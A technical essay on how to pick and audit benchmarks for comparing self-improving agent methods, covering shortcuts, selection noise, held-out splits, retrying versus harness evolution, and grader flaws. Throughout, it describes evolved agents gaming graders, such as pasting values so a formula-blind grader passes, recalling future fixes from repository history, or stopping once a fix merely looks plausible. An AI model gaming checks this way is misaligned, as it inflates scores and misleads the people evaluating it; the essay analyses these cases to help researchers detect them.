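# Choosing benchmarks for self-improving agents: few shortcuts and a meaningful distribution shift

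## What is being compared, and what a benchmark can get wrong

A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The program assembles the text the model reads, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, until the task ends. Everything around the model is called the harness. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes the tools, the context, the memory, the skills (reusable instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts) and the code that connects them among the harness's parts. A self-improving agent method, or evolution method, is a procedure that changes an agent based on its own experience and carries the changes to later tasks. Researchers compare these methods on benchmarks, fixed collections of tasks with an automatic grader.

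Self-improvement differs from ordinary retrying because its changes carry over into later behaviour. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) require an update to come from the agent's own attempts or feedback and to have a persistent effect on behaviour. An agent that notices a mistake, fixes it and forgets the episode does not qualify. They also require some self-initiated exploration, but apply this criterion loosely because full autonomy is still a goal.

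Self-improvement can change the model or the harness. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe updates to the model's weights as slower but more stable, and updates to the harness, which they call the scaffold, as faster and easier to reverse. Most of the comparative evidence from 2026 is about harness updates with the weights frozen.

### The improvement loop

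Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, ran seven evolution methods on six models and describe one loop that underlies them all. A round goes like this:

1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks. Each complete attempt at one task is a rollout, and it leaves a score and a trace, the record of what the model wrote, which commands ran and what came back.
2. A proposer, itself a language model, reads the scores and traces and writes an update: a changed prompt, memory, skill or piece of harness code.
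3. A selector runs the changed agent, compares its score with the current agent's, and keeps the update if the score rises.
4. The next round starts from whichever version survived.

Let H be the current harness, H′ the harness with the update, and S the measured score. The next round uses H′ if S(H′) > S(H) and H otherwise, so the choice depends only on S. The measured score can differ from the harness's quality because an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. So S(H) = Q(H) + ε, where the quality Q(H) is the average score over many repetitions and ε is noise.

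The seven methods fill in the loop differently. The table gives the settings that Zeng and colleagues used on three of their benchmarks.

| Method | What it changes | What the proposer writes | How it decides what to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt-Lite | skill document | one edit per round, at most 10 rounds | looks for a rise of at least 2 points on the selection tasks |
| GEPA | prompt | one full rewrite per iteration | tries the rewrite on 3 learning tasks, then scores survivors on the selection tasks |
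| Trace2Skill | skill document | one patch per rollout, merged at the end | keeps everything |
| ReasoningBank | memory | up to 3 memories per task | keeps everything |
| HarnessLens | instructions, skills, tool descriptions | one edit per cycle | compares old and new on 5 or 6 learning tasks, then scores confirmed edits on the selection tasks |
| Meta-Harness | harness code | one new program per round | takes the best of 5 on the learning tasks |
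| AHE | the agent's whole workspace | code edits each round | takes the best of 5 on the selection tasks |

Trace2Skill and ReasoningBank have no real selector in these settings. Zeng and colleagues treat them as the limiting case, in which the selector accepts every candidate, including those that make the agent worse.

An agent's behavior can change while its model's weights stay fixed. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, the agent has 50 steps to reach a household goal, and it runs out of steps if it keeps returning to cupboards it has already searched. A proposer can use traces of these failures to write a short search rule: check the open surfaces in numbered order, then open the closed containers, and never return to an empty location. Adding this rule to the prompt is a prompt update. The same lesson could instead be stored in a memory that the harness retrieves for similar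 goals, in a skill document on finding objects, or in a few lines of code that remove each searched location from the list of options. In each case, the agent behaves differently because the model reads different text or because the code around it permits different actions.

### Artifacts and shortcuts

The same loop can go wrong on SpreadsheetBench, where the agent writes code that edits a workbook. In one version of the benchmark, which departs from the official evaluation, the grader reads formula cells without recalculating them, so a correct formula counts as an empty cell. A one-sentence update telling the agent to compute the result in Python and write the number, never a formula, raises the score without making the agent any better at spreadsheets. The agent may even become less useful to someone who wants a workbook that still updates when the inputs change. Zeng and colleagues audited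 large reported gains and traced many of them to single sentences of this kind.

The grader's blindness to formulas is a benchmark artifact: a feature of a benchmark's tasks, format or grader that earns score without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The habit of pasting in values is a shortcut, a behaviour that exploits an artifact. (Zeng and colleagues, like many others, use "artifact" for the thing a method changes. The word has an older use in benchmark research, for flaws in the data, and "update" avoids the clash.)

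*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) distinguishes task-specific shortcuts from benchmark-wide ones. A task-specific shortcut works only on particular tasks, as when a harness recognises one question's ID and opens the document known to hold the answer. It fails on tasks new to the method, so testing on held-out tasks exposes it. A benchmark-wide shortcut works on nearly all tasks because it exploits something they share, usually the protocol, which is the way a benchmark presents its tasks (file layout, field order, tool names, feedback format). Held-out tasks use the same protocol, so the shortcut still works on them.

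OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about U.S. Treasury Bulletins, illustrates the second kind. In the full release, 58.1% of the questions mention a numerical scale such as millions, and in the converted documents, 95.2% of the statements of units are followed by a table on the next nonblank line. A proposer could therefore write a harness that finds units by reading the line above a table. Zhu and colleagues give this as a hypothetical example. They did not find a harness that did exactly this, but they found one whose gain depended on how the search tool formatted its results.

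An evolution method is supposed to fit the harness to the documents and tools at hand. Zhu and colleagues distinguish this legitimate adaptation from shortcuts by asking what a gain relies on. A gain is adaptation if it relies on information that solving the task requires, and a shortcut if it relies on a regularity that this release happens to have and the task does not need. For example, an instruction to keep an explicit unit for every number is adaptation because it uses what the documents contain. In a multiple-choice test, writing the answer in a form the grader can parse is adaptation, but preferring option C because it is often correct is a shortcut. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real code repositories, learning a project's test framework is adaptation, while reading the future fix in the repository's history, which the test environments once left accessible,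 is a shortcut.

To apply the test, whoever sets up a comparison still has to decide which features of the protocol count as guaranteed in deployment, preferably before seeing which ones the winning method used. For example, if a tool's provider guarantees the field names in its output, code that reads the output by field name relies on a contract, but code that relies on the order of the fields, which nobody guarantees, will break when the order changes.

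### Why an optimiser finds shortcuts so readily

An agent with a fixed harness attempts the tasks and gets a score, and nothing about the agent changes. If it writes values where another agent would write formulas, it benefits from the flaw by accident.

An evolution method receives the scores, so its proposer can compare the rollouts that passed with those that failed. With the flawed SpreadsheetBench grader, this comparison easily reveals that formulas fail and pasted values pass. Making that a rule is a sensible response to the feedback and requires no intent to cheat or awareness that the grader is broken. The method also gets many tries. Zeng and colleagues gave GEPA a budget of 829 scoring calls for one run on SpreadsheetBench, and anything that scored along the way could become the starting point for the next attempt.

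The selector then biases the search further toward benchmark-wide shortcuts, because it can detect large gains more reliably than small ones. Zeng and colleagues define an evaluation's resolution as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. Their SpreadsheetBench split has 39 selection tasks, each pass or fail, so each task counts for about 2.6 points, and one lucky pass clears SkillOpt-Lite's 2-point threshold. A real but narrow improvement that adds one or two passes is therefore hard to distinguish from luck. A formatting rule that turns a third of the tasks from fail to pass adds about 33 points, and even a very noisy selector will keep it. Benchmark-wide shortcuts improve most tasks at once, which is how Zeng and colleagues explain the very large gains in the literature.

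But a large gain does not prove that a benchmark has a shortcut. The household search rule helps on many tasks at once, as a shortcut would, yet Zeng and colleagues found no shortcut in ALFWorld's evaluation.

### Earlier cases in machine learning

Many of these problems were known before agents could rewrite their own instructions. The clearest precedent comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. For two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote the hypotheses themselves. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier that saw only the hypothesis, so it should have done little better than guessing. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly,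 against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. The classifier could pick up on the workers' writing habits, such as using words like "nobody" and "never" in contradictions and often adding a purpose or a cause to neutral sentences.

Stronger models relied on the same clues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into the examples their classifier got right and those it got wrong. DIIN, the best of the three models they retrained, scored 93.4% on the first part and 72.7% on the second.

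MultiNLI has two test sets, one from the same domains as the training data and one from other domains. The classifier that saw no premises scored 53.9% on the familiar domains and 52.3% on the unfamiliar ones, while guessing the most common label gives about 35% on either. The shortcut worked almost as well on new subject matter, presumably because the workers wrote both sets under the same instructions.

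Removing artifacts from the data afterwards proved difficult because it can create new ones. If one deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then signals that the label is entailment or neutral. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) points out that a test set distributed like the training data overstates the performance of models that use artifacts, which is a reason to test them on a different dataset.

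*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes the general pattern, where shortcuts are predictive rules that a model picks up from its data. Zhu and colleagues observe that harness evolution adds another route, because the proposer can write the shortcut into the harness as code. In an earlier test on fresh data, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). The classifiers they tested scored lower on the new images than on the old.

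### Three sets of tasks, and a difference between them

A sound comparison of evolution methods uses three separate sets of tasks. The proposer works from the learning tasks, the selector chooses among updates based on their results on the selection tasks, and the test tasks are only for the final measurement. Papers usually call these the training, validation and test sets. Zeng and colleagues divided SpreadsheetBench into 80 learning, 39 selection and 281 test tasks, and Terminal-Bench, a smaller benchmark of command-line work, into 18, 18 and 53.

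The score on the selection tasks can't also be used as the final result, because the selector kept updates that scored high on those tasks, including any that did so by luck. Zeng and colleagues checked this on Terminal-Bench by re-running every intermediate version from runs of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA on the same selection tasks. The gains recorded during the original runs grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points, but the changes measured in the re-runs ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points.

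A comparison should report the gain on the test tasks, which is the changed agent's score minus the starting agent's score on the same tasks under the same conditions. The gain cannot exceed the headroom, the difference between the best attainable score and the starting score. Two methods' gains are comparable only under a matched budget, meaning that both methods are allowed the same amount of rollouts, tokens, time and feedback.

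Drawing the three sets at random from one benchmark gives the test new tasks but no new conditions. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the tasks or conditions an agent learned on and those it faces in the test, such as different documents, file layouts or kinds of problem. Someone choosing between evolution methods wants to know whether they produce transferable improvements, which are gains that persist on tasks or conditions absent from both learning and selection.

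A benchmark for this purpose has to meet two requirements:

- The easiest way to score must be to get better at the task.
- The test must differ from the learning tasks in a way that a real improvement survives and a shortcut does not.

If it is easier to raise the score than to get better at the task, a method that keeps any change that raises the score will tend to find shortcuts, and the comparison ends up ranking methods by how fast they discover something like a formatting rule. The test also has to differ from the tasks used for improvement, because nobody can list every artifact in advance. Zhu and colleagues make this point about protocols, whose regularities are open-ended and show up only when a particular harness exploits them.

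The kind of difference between the learning tasks and the test tasks matters more than its size. MultiNLI's unfamiliar domains changed the topic but not the workers' habits, so the shortcut still worked. A shift can also be too large. The household search rule is a real improvement, but it wouldn't help an agent repair a software package, so a gain of zero there wouldn't be evidence against the rule. Changing the test tasks also can't fix a benchmark whose grader is broken throughout. A grader that reads formulas as empty cells will do so on every spreadsheet in the test, however much the spreadsheets differ from the learning tasks.

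## Checking that the benchmark rewards a better agent and not more attempts

A benchmark with a sound grader can still be useless for comparing evolution methods. An agent that fails a task once will often pass it on the third try with nothing changed, and an evolution method makes hundreds of tries as it runs. If most of the score still to be gained comes from retrying, the comparison favours whichever method retried most, even if its final harness is no better than the one it started with.

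A screen that takes little compute can catch this problem before the full comparison. It should check whether the score rises when the harness improves and the model stays the same, whether a better harness could earn the points the agent still misses, and whether the feedback is detailed enough for a proposer to learn from. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harness evolution with plain retrying on one benchmark that turned out to be poorly suited and two that were better suited.

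### Four ways to spend five attempts

Wang and colleagues criticized earlier work for not comparing evolved harnesses with an agent that uses the same compute on retries, and for taking final measurements on the tasks whose tests guided the search. To separate the effects of retrying and of measuring on the search tasks, they gave four procedures the same budget of K rollouts per task, with K = 5 in the main experiments.

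In their notation, a rollout y comes from running the model on a task x with a harness h. If the task has unit tests g (small programs that check the result), R(y, g) is 1 when the rollout passes and 0 when it fails. The four procedures are:

- Parallel sampling runs five independent rollouts with the same harness. With tests, it returns any rollout for which R = 1. Without tests, the model looks at its own five candidates and picks one.
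- Sequential refinement also keeps the harness fixed, but runs the attempts one after another. Before each new attempt the agent reads a summary of the last one and, if there are tests, whether it passed. Without tests, the last attempt counts.
- Harness evolution runs one rollout on every task in a batch, then gives the traces to a meta-agent (the proposer of the earlier loop), which writes the next harness for the whole batch. After five harnesses it keeps the one with the highest total score, or simply the latest if there are no tests.
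- Harness scaling rewrites the harness between attempts at a single task. It resembles sequential refinement, except that the lesson from the last attempt goes into the prompt, the memory or the tools.

Only harness evolution produces something meant for other tasks. Wang and colleagues evolved the harness with AHE, one of the seven methods in the earlier table. They switched off the component that fetches outside harnesses already tuned to the benchmark.

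### Terminal-Bench: retrying beats rewriting

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, 28 of which have been repaired since the previous version. Wang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on it, starting from a harness with a single shell tool, and averaged two runs. The table shows the means over the three models, as percentages of tasks.

| Procedure | No tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
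|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Normally pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@5 is the share of tasks that at least one of five attempts solves. Parallel sampling has the same value in both columns because it uses the tests to select a passing attempt from the five. The 12-point gap between 82.0 and 69.7 therefore roughly measures the benefit of five attempts and a reliable checker, not a difference in agent quality. The relevant figure for the harness is the rise of about 2 points, from 67.6 to 69.7, on the same tasks that the method had learned on.

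In the last column every procedure gets five attempts, and evolution still comes last. It trails parallel sampling mostly because of GPT-5.4 mini, which solved 64.6% of the tasks with evolution and 74.1% with sampling. GPT-5.4 did better with evolution, solving 89.3% of the tasks compared with 87.1% with sampling.

Without tests, evolution lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3 to 69.7. The meta-agent had only the model's own interpretation of its traces, and a mistaken diagnosis then affected every task in the batch.

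When the budget was doubled to K = 10 with Claude Opus 4.6, evolution still reached only 73.6 with tests, against 88.7 for parallel sampling. Harness scaling did slightly better than both retrying procedures at this budget, with 90.5 on pass@1 and 94.4 on pass@10. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences among the top scores to variation between runs. Still, harness scaling's lead is a reason not to read the study as showing that changes to a harness can never help on this benchmark.

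To test what carries over to new tasks, Wang and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 learning, 10 selection and 34 test tasks, and gave the final harness one attempt at each test task. The average score was 63.2 both before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With K = 10, Opus went from 63.3 to 63.0. Each of the 34 test tasks is worth 2.9 points in a single run, so a test this small could miss a true gain of a few points.

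Most of the edits were sensible. Under harness evolution, the meta-agent told the agent to produce its deliverables early and to recheck the constraints before finishing. When such advice stopped helping, it added code that tracks the number of turns left. Under harness scaling, it recorded fixes for specific tasks. After a failed attempt to build the CompCert compiler, for example, it noted which version of the Coq proof assistant to install, and for a task about counting tokens it put facts about that one dataset into the prompt. Such notes help only on later attempts at the same task. Some hard tasks kept failing whatever the harness contained.

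Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell and a basic prompt are already enough for most of the tasks these models can solve, and that the remaining failures come from the model. Their results give a rough idea of the room for improvement. The starting score of 67.6 leaves 32.4 points to gain. Parallel sampling adds 14.4 points without changing the agent, and sequential refinement adds another 5.1, which leaves about 13 points that neither form of retrying reached.

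Anyone screening a benchmark can make the same calculation by running the starting harness five times on each task and sorting the tasks into those it always, sometimes and never solves. A better harness can still earn points on the tasks that are sometimes solved, by making the agent more reliable, but retrying earns many of the same points. Solving tasks that the starting harness never solves is the strongest evidence that a new harness is better. If a strong existing harness doesn't solve any of them either, the benchmark probably measures the model rather than the harness.

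### When a reusable harness would pay for itself

Parallel sampling needs five rollouts for every new task, and the 82.0 depends on having tests for all of those tasks. Evolving a harness takes a lot of compute up front, but the harness can then work in a single attempt per task, without tests. So evolution could score lower than parallel sampling at K = 5 and still be the better choice for someone with thousands of tasks to run.

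The held-out experiment gives enough numbers to estimate the break-even point. Running five harnesses once on each of 45 learning tasks takes 225 rollouts. If each harness also gets one rollout on each of the 10 selection tasks, that adds 50, for a fixed total of N = 275. Sampling with k = 5 takes k − 1 = 4 extra rollouts on every new task. Over n new tasks, the extra rollouts match the fixed total when 4n = 275, or at about 69 tasks.

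But this assumes that the evolved harness solves as many tasks in one attempt as sampling does in five, a gain of 14.4 points. For a smaller gain, one can compare the extra rollouts spent per additional task solved. Let s be the gain from sampling and g the evolved harness's gain on new tasks, both as fractions. Over n new tasks, sampling spends (k − 1)/s rollouts for each additional success, and evolution spends N/(n·g). Evolution is therefore cheaper once

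n > N·s / ((k − 1)·g).

The break-even point depends a lot on whether the agent can use tests to check its sampled attempts. With tests, it can make attempts one at a time and stop at the first pass. Since 67.6% of first attempts pass, it then needs at most 4 × 0.324, or about 1.3, extra rollouts per task on average, which raises the break-even point. Without tests, the gain from sampling shrinks to 4.1 points (from 68.2 to 72.3), which lowers the break-even point considerably.

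| Evolved harness's gain on new tasks | Against five attempts with tests | Against stopping at the first pass | Against five attempts without tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 points | 69 tasks | 213 tasks | 20 tasks |
| 5 points | 198 tasks | 612 tasks | 57 tasks |
| 2 points | 495 tasks | 1,528 tasks | 141 tasks |
| 0 points | never | never | never |

The objection is strongest in the last column, where the learning tasks have tests and the later tasks don't. In this common situation, even a gain of 5 points would need at most 57 later tasks to make up for the resources used for learning. But Wang and colleagues measured an average gain of zero on held-out tasks, and without a gain, no number of later tasks would make up for those resources.

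The calculation leaves out the cost of writing the edits. Wang and colleagues also left it out on Terminal-Bench, because they consider it very small compared with the cost of a rollout. But it isn't always small, since Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Evo-Bench* that the harness-writing model alone cost from under $1 to over $500 per run, depending on the model.

### Games, where the harness had more to offer

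Wang and colleagues then looked for tasks that had more room for improvement, depended more on the harness and gave richer feedback, and chose two sets of games. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score for each level is the squared ratio of human actions to agent actions, capped at 1.15, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In the five games from EdgeBench, the agent writes a program that plays a game such as NetHack or runs a theme park, submits it, and gets back a score and comments.

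Here they compared only sequential refinement and harness scaling. The table sets the results beside the same comparison on Terminal-Bench.

| Benchmark and model | Sequential refinement | Harness scaling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, three models, no tests | 69.3 | 71.8 | +2.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, three models, tests, pass@5 | 87.1 | 85.6 | −1.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 | +34.2 |
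| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 38.2 | +17.1 |
| EdgeBench games, Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.3 | 54.7 | +6.4 |
| EdgeBench games, GPT-5.4 | 45.9 | 49.8 | +3.9 |

The ARC-AGI-3 gains are large and fairly widespread. With harness scaling, Opus 4.8 scored higher on 19 of the 25 public games and GPT-5.6 Terra on 18. Both procedures had 2,000 actions per game and started from VISTA, a harness built for these games, with its memory functions switched off. Part of the gain comes from switching memory back on, since Opus reached 59.3 and Terra 25.9 when the agent could write only to its memory. The rest came when the agent could also write skills, tools and hooks (rules that run automatically on certain events), and it mostly wrote tools.

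The game tr87, in which the player matches small glyphs, shows what the tools did. With memory alone, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the glyphs as 7 × 7 cells when they were 5 × 5, fell back on trying combinations, and had cleared one of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could change the full harness, it wrote a tool that read the exact cells and another that compared glyphs under rotation and reflection, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions. Note-taking could not have fixed the misreading, so the harness was the bottleneck here.

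The EdgeBench results are weaker. Harness scaling won 7 of the 10 pairings of game and model. Both sides had 12 hours, including time spent editing, so harness scaling could fall behind early on. After two hours of a transport-business game, GPT-5.4 stood at 20.6 with harness scaling and 49.5 without, and the score with harness scaling never quite caught up.

These results are not evidence of transfer, because the agent adapted its harness to each game separately. In tr87 it wrote 17 different tools, roughly one for each level's layout. The reported score is also the best the agent reached along the way. Wang and colleagues chose this design because they wanted the best result on each game, and they did not run harness evolution with one shared harness across games. The results therefore show that harness changes can matter, but not whether an evolution method could find changes that help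 on a game it hasn't seen. One precedent is discouraging. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-made harness on a game the harness's makers knew, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

We also can't easily tell which property of the games made the difference. They have more headroom and finer feedback than Terminal-Bench, but Wang and colleagues also changed the models, the starting harness and the length of the runs. They varied feedback and little else only on Terminal-Bench, which they ran with and without tests. Evolution finished 0.8 points below the starting harness when run without tests and 2.1 points above it when run with them. The difference is small but in the expected direction. It is sensible to look for detailed feedback in a benchmark, but more because of how the loop works than because a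 clean experiment supports it.

### Selecting tasks that respond to the harness

If a benchmark's scores depend too little on the harness, one can try to keep only the tasks whose scores do depend on it. Huang and colleagues built Evo-Bench this way. Evo-Bench compares how well language models write harnesses, with the evolution procedure and the task-solving model held fixed, but the same way of selecting tasks would also work for comparing methods.

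They began by having four models evolve the same minimal harness on 320 auxiliary tasks that don't appear in the benchmark. From the 73 resulting versions they picked 12 that differed from one another, three from each model. They then ran all 12 on 2,329 candidate tasks from five public benchmarks, which cover web search, expert exam questions, office work and general agent tasks. For each task x they computed

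Sens(x) = corr(m_h(x), Q_h(−x)),

the correlation across the 12 harnesses between m_h(x), the score of harness h on this task, and Q_h(−x), its average score on all the other tasks. A high value means that the harnesses which do well in general also do well on this task.

Correlation is a better criterion here than variance. Suppose four harnesses average 30, 35, 40 and 45 points. A task that the two weaker ones fail and the two stronger ones pass has a sensitivity of 0.89. A task that only the weakest and the strongest pass has the same variance but a sensitivity of zero, because success on it has no linear relation to a harness's average score.

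Of the 2,329 candidate tasks, 397 had a sensitivity of zero or below. The share ranged from 6% in BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, to 44% in GDPval, a set of office assignments. Huang and colleagues removed these 397 tasks, grouped the rest by difficulty and took the most sensitive tasks in each group. They later restored eight of the removed tasks, which had slightly negative sensitivity, to fill a quota. They split the final set at random into 160 selection tasks and 448 test tasks.

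On the finished benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol produced the best harness, which raised the overall score from 29.7 to 46.3. Search rose by 32.8 points, general tasks by 11.0 and office tasks by 3.2. The benchmark weights these domains 2, 1 and 2, so search accounts for about 13 of the 16.6 points gained. The starting harness had a shell but no dedicated web tools, and search and page-fetching tools were among the first things the models added. This is a real improvement, but any engineer would have made it at the start.

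This kind of selection makes gains look bigger than they would on the original benchmarks, because it removes tasks where a better harness doesn't help. That is fine for ranking methods, but it would be misleading to quote the 16.6 points as the gain from harness evolution on ordinary search and office work.

The way the tasks were chosen may also have biased the ranking. The selection used harnesses built by four models. Three of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, hold the top three places out of nine, and the fourth, Claude Sonnet 5, isn't in the ranking. The top three may simply be the best of the nine, but if each model tends to build the same sort of harness every time, the selection will have favoured tasks that suit their harnesses. Researchers comparing methods can avoid this bias by choosing tasks with harnesses that none of the competing methods produced.

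Twelve harnesses is also a small sample for estimating a correlation. For a task with no relation to harness quality, the estimated correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so roughly half of such tasks would pass the filter. Some of the measured sensitivity is therefore due to chance and won't appear in the next run.

A shortcut can also look just like sensitivity, which is more worrying when comparing methods. The SpreadsheetBench grader that reads formulas as empty cells is an example. If the better-scoring harnesses all paste in values, the tasks where pasting raises the score will correlate strongly with the average score, and the procedure will pick them first. Selecting for sensitivity is therefore safe only on a benchmark whose large gains someone has already inspected.

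Researchers can guard against inflated gains by keeping a random sample of the tasks rejected during selection and reporting the gain separately for the selected tasks and for that sample.

### Headroom changes with the model and the date

Wang and colleagues picked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra for ARC-AGI-3 because these models could make progress on the games without finishing them all. That choice was soon out of date, because VISTA reportedly achieved perfect scores on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5. Repeating the experiment with that model and harness would leave no room for improvement, so every evolution method would tie at a gain of about zero.

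Scores on the benchmark's official tests rose just as fast. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model in late July. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

On the same list, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 5.81% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.82%, so a comparison that uses a smaller model still has over 90 points of headroom. It is less clear how much of that headroom a method can reach. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra started well below Opus 4.8 and gained half as much, perhaps because a weaker model writes weaker tools or uses them less.

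A benchmark's headroom depends on the harness as much as on the date. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for all providers and lets the model carry forward notes of its choice. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Both scores date from early September, so with the Provider Adapter the strongest model had used up the headroom within about half a year of the benchmark's launch. With reasoning effort set to low, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, which leaves 82.5 points of headroom with the Standard harness and 2 with the Provider Adapter.

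OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. An evolution method that started from the official harness could have gained 25 points by rediscovering two settings that OpenAI already used in its products. Starting from the strongest harness available avoids crediting a method for such rediscoveries, though it makes the gains smaller and less impressive.

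Headroom can also shrink because model developers train on similar material. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. An old headroom figure may therefore be wrong even for games that nobody outside ARC Prize has seen, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic trained for the format. The screen needs to use the same model, starting harness and reasoning settings as the planned comparison, and to be run close to the same date.

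## Finding shortcuts before trusting a gain

A benchmark can respond strongly to changes in the harness simply because its grader is flawed. Someone planning a comparison can look for such flaws in seven steps:

1. Read the grader's code and compare the release with the benchmark's official evaluation.
2. Run agents that do no real work and see what they score.
3. Run the methods, then read the updates they keep and a sample of the traces that passed.
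4. Add the single most suspicious rule to the starting agent and compare the result with the evolved agent.
5. Repair the grader.
6. Re-score the starting agent and the evolved agents.
7. Run the methods again from scratch with the repaired grader.

The first two steps can rule out a benchmark before any evolution runs, which are the expensive part. The other five follow the gain audit by Zeng and colleagues, who re-examined the largest reported gains on twelve benchmarks using GPT-5.4 nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They audited updates from their own runs on SpreadsheetBench, OfficeQA and ALFWorld. For the other nine benchmarks, they gave the three models the prompts and skills released with GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite.

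### Reading the grader and the release

A grader can reject correct work or accept work that is wrong or unfinished. OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks found both problems.

The first audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covers 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests require an implementation detail the description never mentions, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features the description doesn't ask for.

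These flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that fails them all can't score much above 84%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%, which left little headroom. A model can still pass some of the flawed problems by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on the project's later release notes. An update that makes the model more likely to recall a project's history could therefore raise the score without improving its programming.

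OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken, while human engineers, five per task, identified 249 broken tasks.

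Some of the broken tasks have low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The two reviews disagreed most about this flaw, which the engineers reported for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. It is also the flaw an evolution method could most easily exploit, by learning to stop as soon as a fix looks plausible. An audit that starts from failures will tend to miss it, because a false pass leaves no failure to investigate. The audit of SWE-bench Verified had this limitation, since it looked only at problems that a strong model often failed. Finding shortcuts therefore also requires checking a sample of passes.

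Comparing the release with the official evaluation can reveal flaws the original never had, as with the SpreadsheetBench grader. Zeng and colleagues found that the OfficeQA version released with SkillOpt-Lite omitted the official instruction to answer with a bare value, although the grader still required an exact match.

Two checklists can help with this step. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* includes checks for task validity, meaning that solving a task requires the intended ability, and outcome validity, meaning that a pass shows the agent solved it. More than half of the benchmarks it covers had implementation flaws. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 30 yes-or-no questions based on past cases of cheating. (This group at UC Berkeley is not the Wang and colleagues who compared retrying with harness evolution.)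 The questions include whether the agent and the grader share an environment, whether the agent can reach the reference answers, and whether the grader relies on output that the agent can alter.

### Agents that do no real work

Running a deliberately useless agent measures how many points a flaw is worth, which a checklist can't do. The simplest such agent submits nothing. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that an agent could pass some tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, by doing nothing, and others by listing every possible answer. A grader that only compares the final state with the expected one will pass an idle agent whenever the task requires no change to that state.

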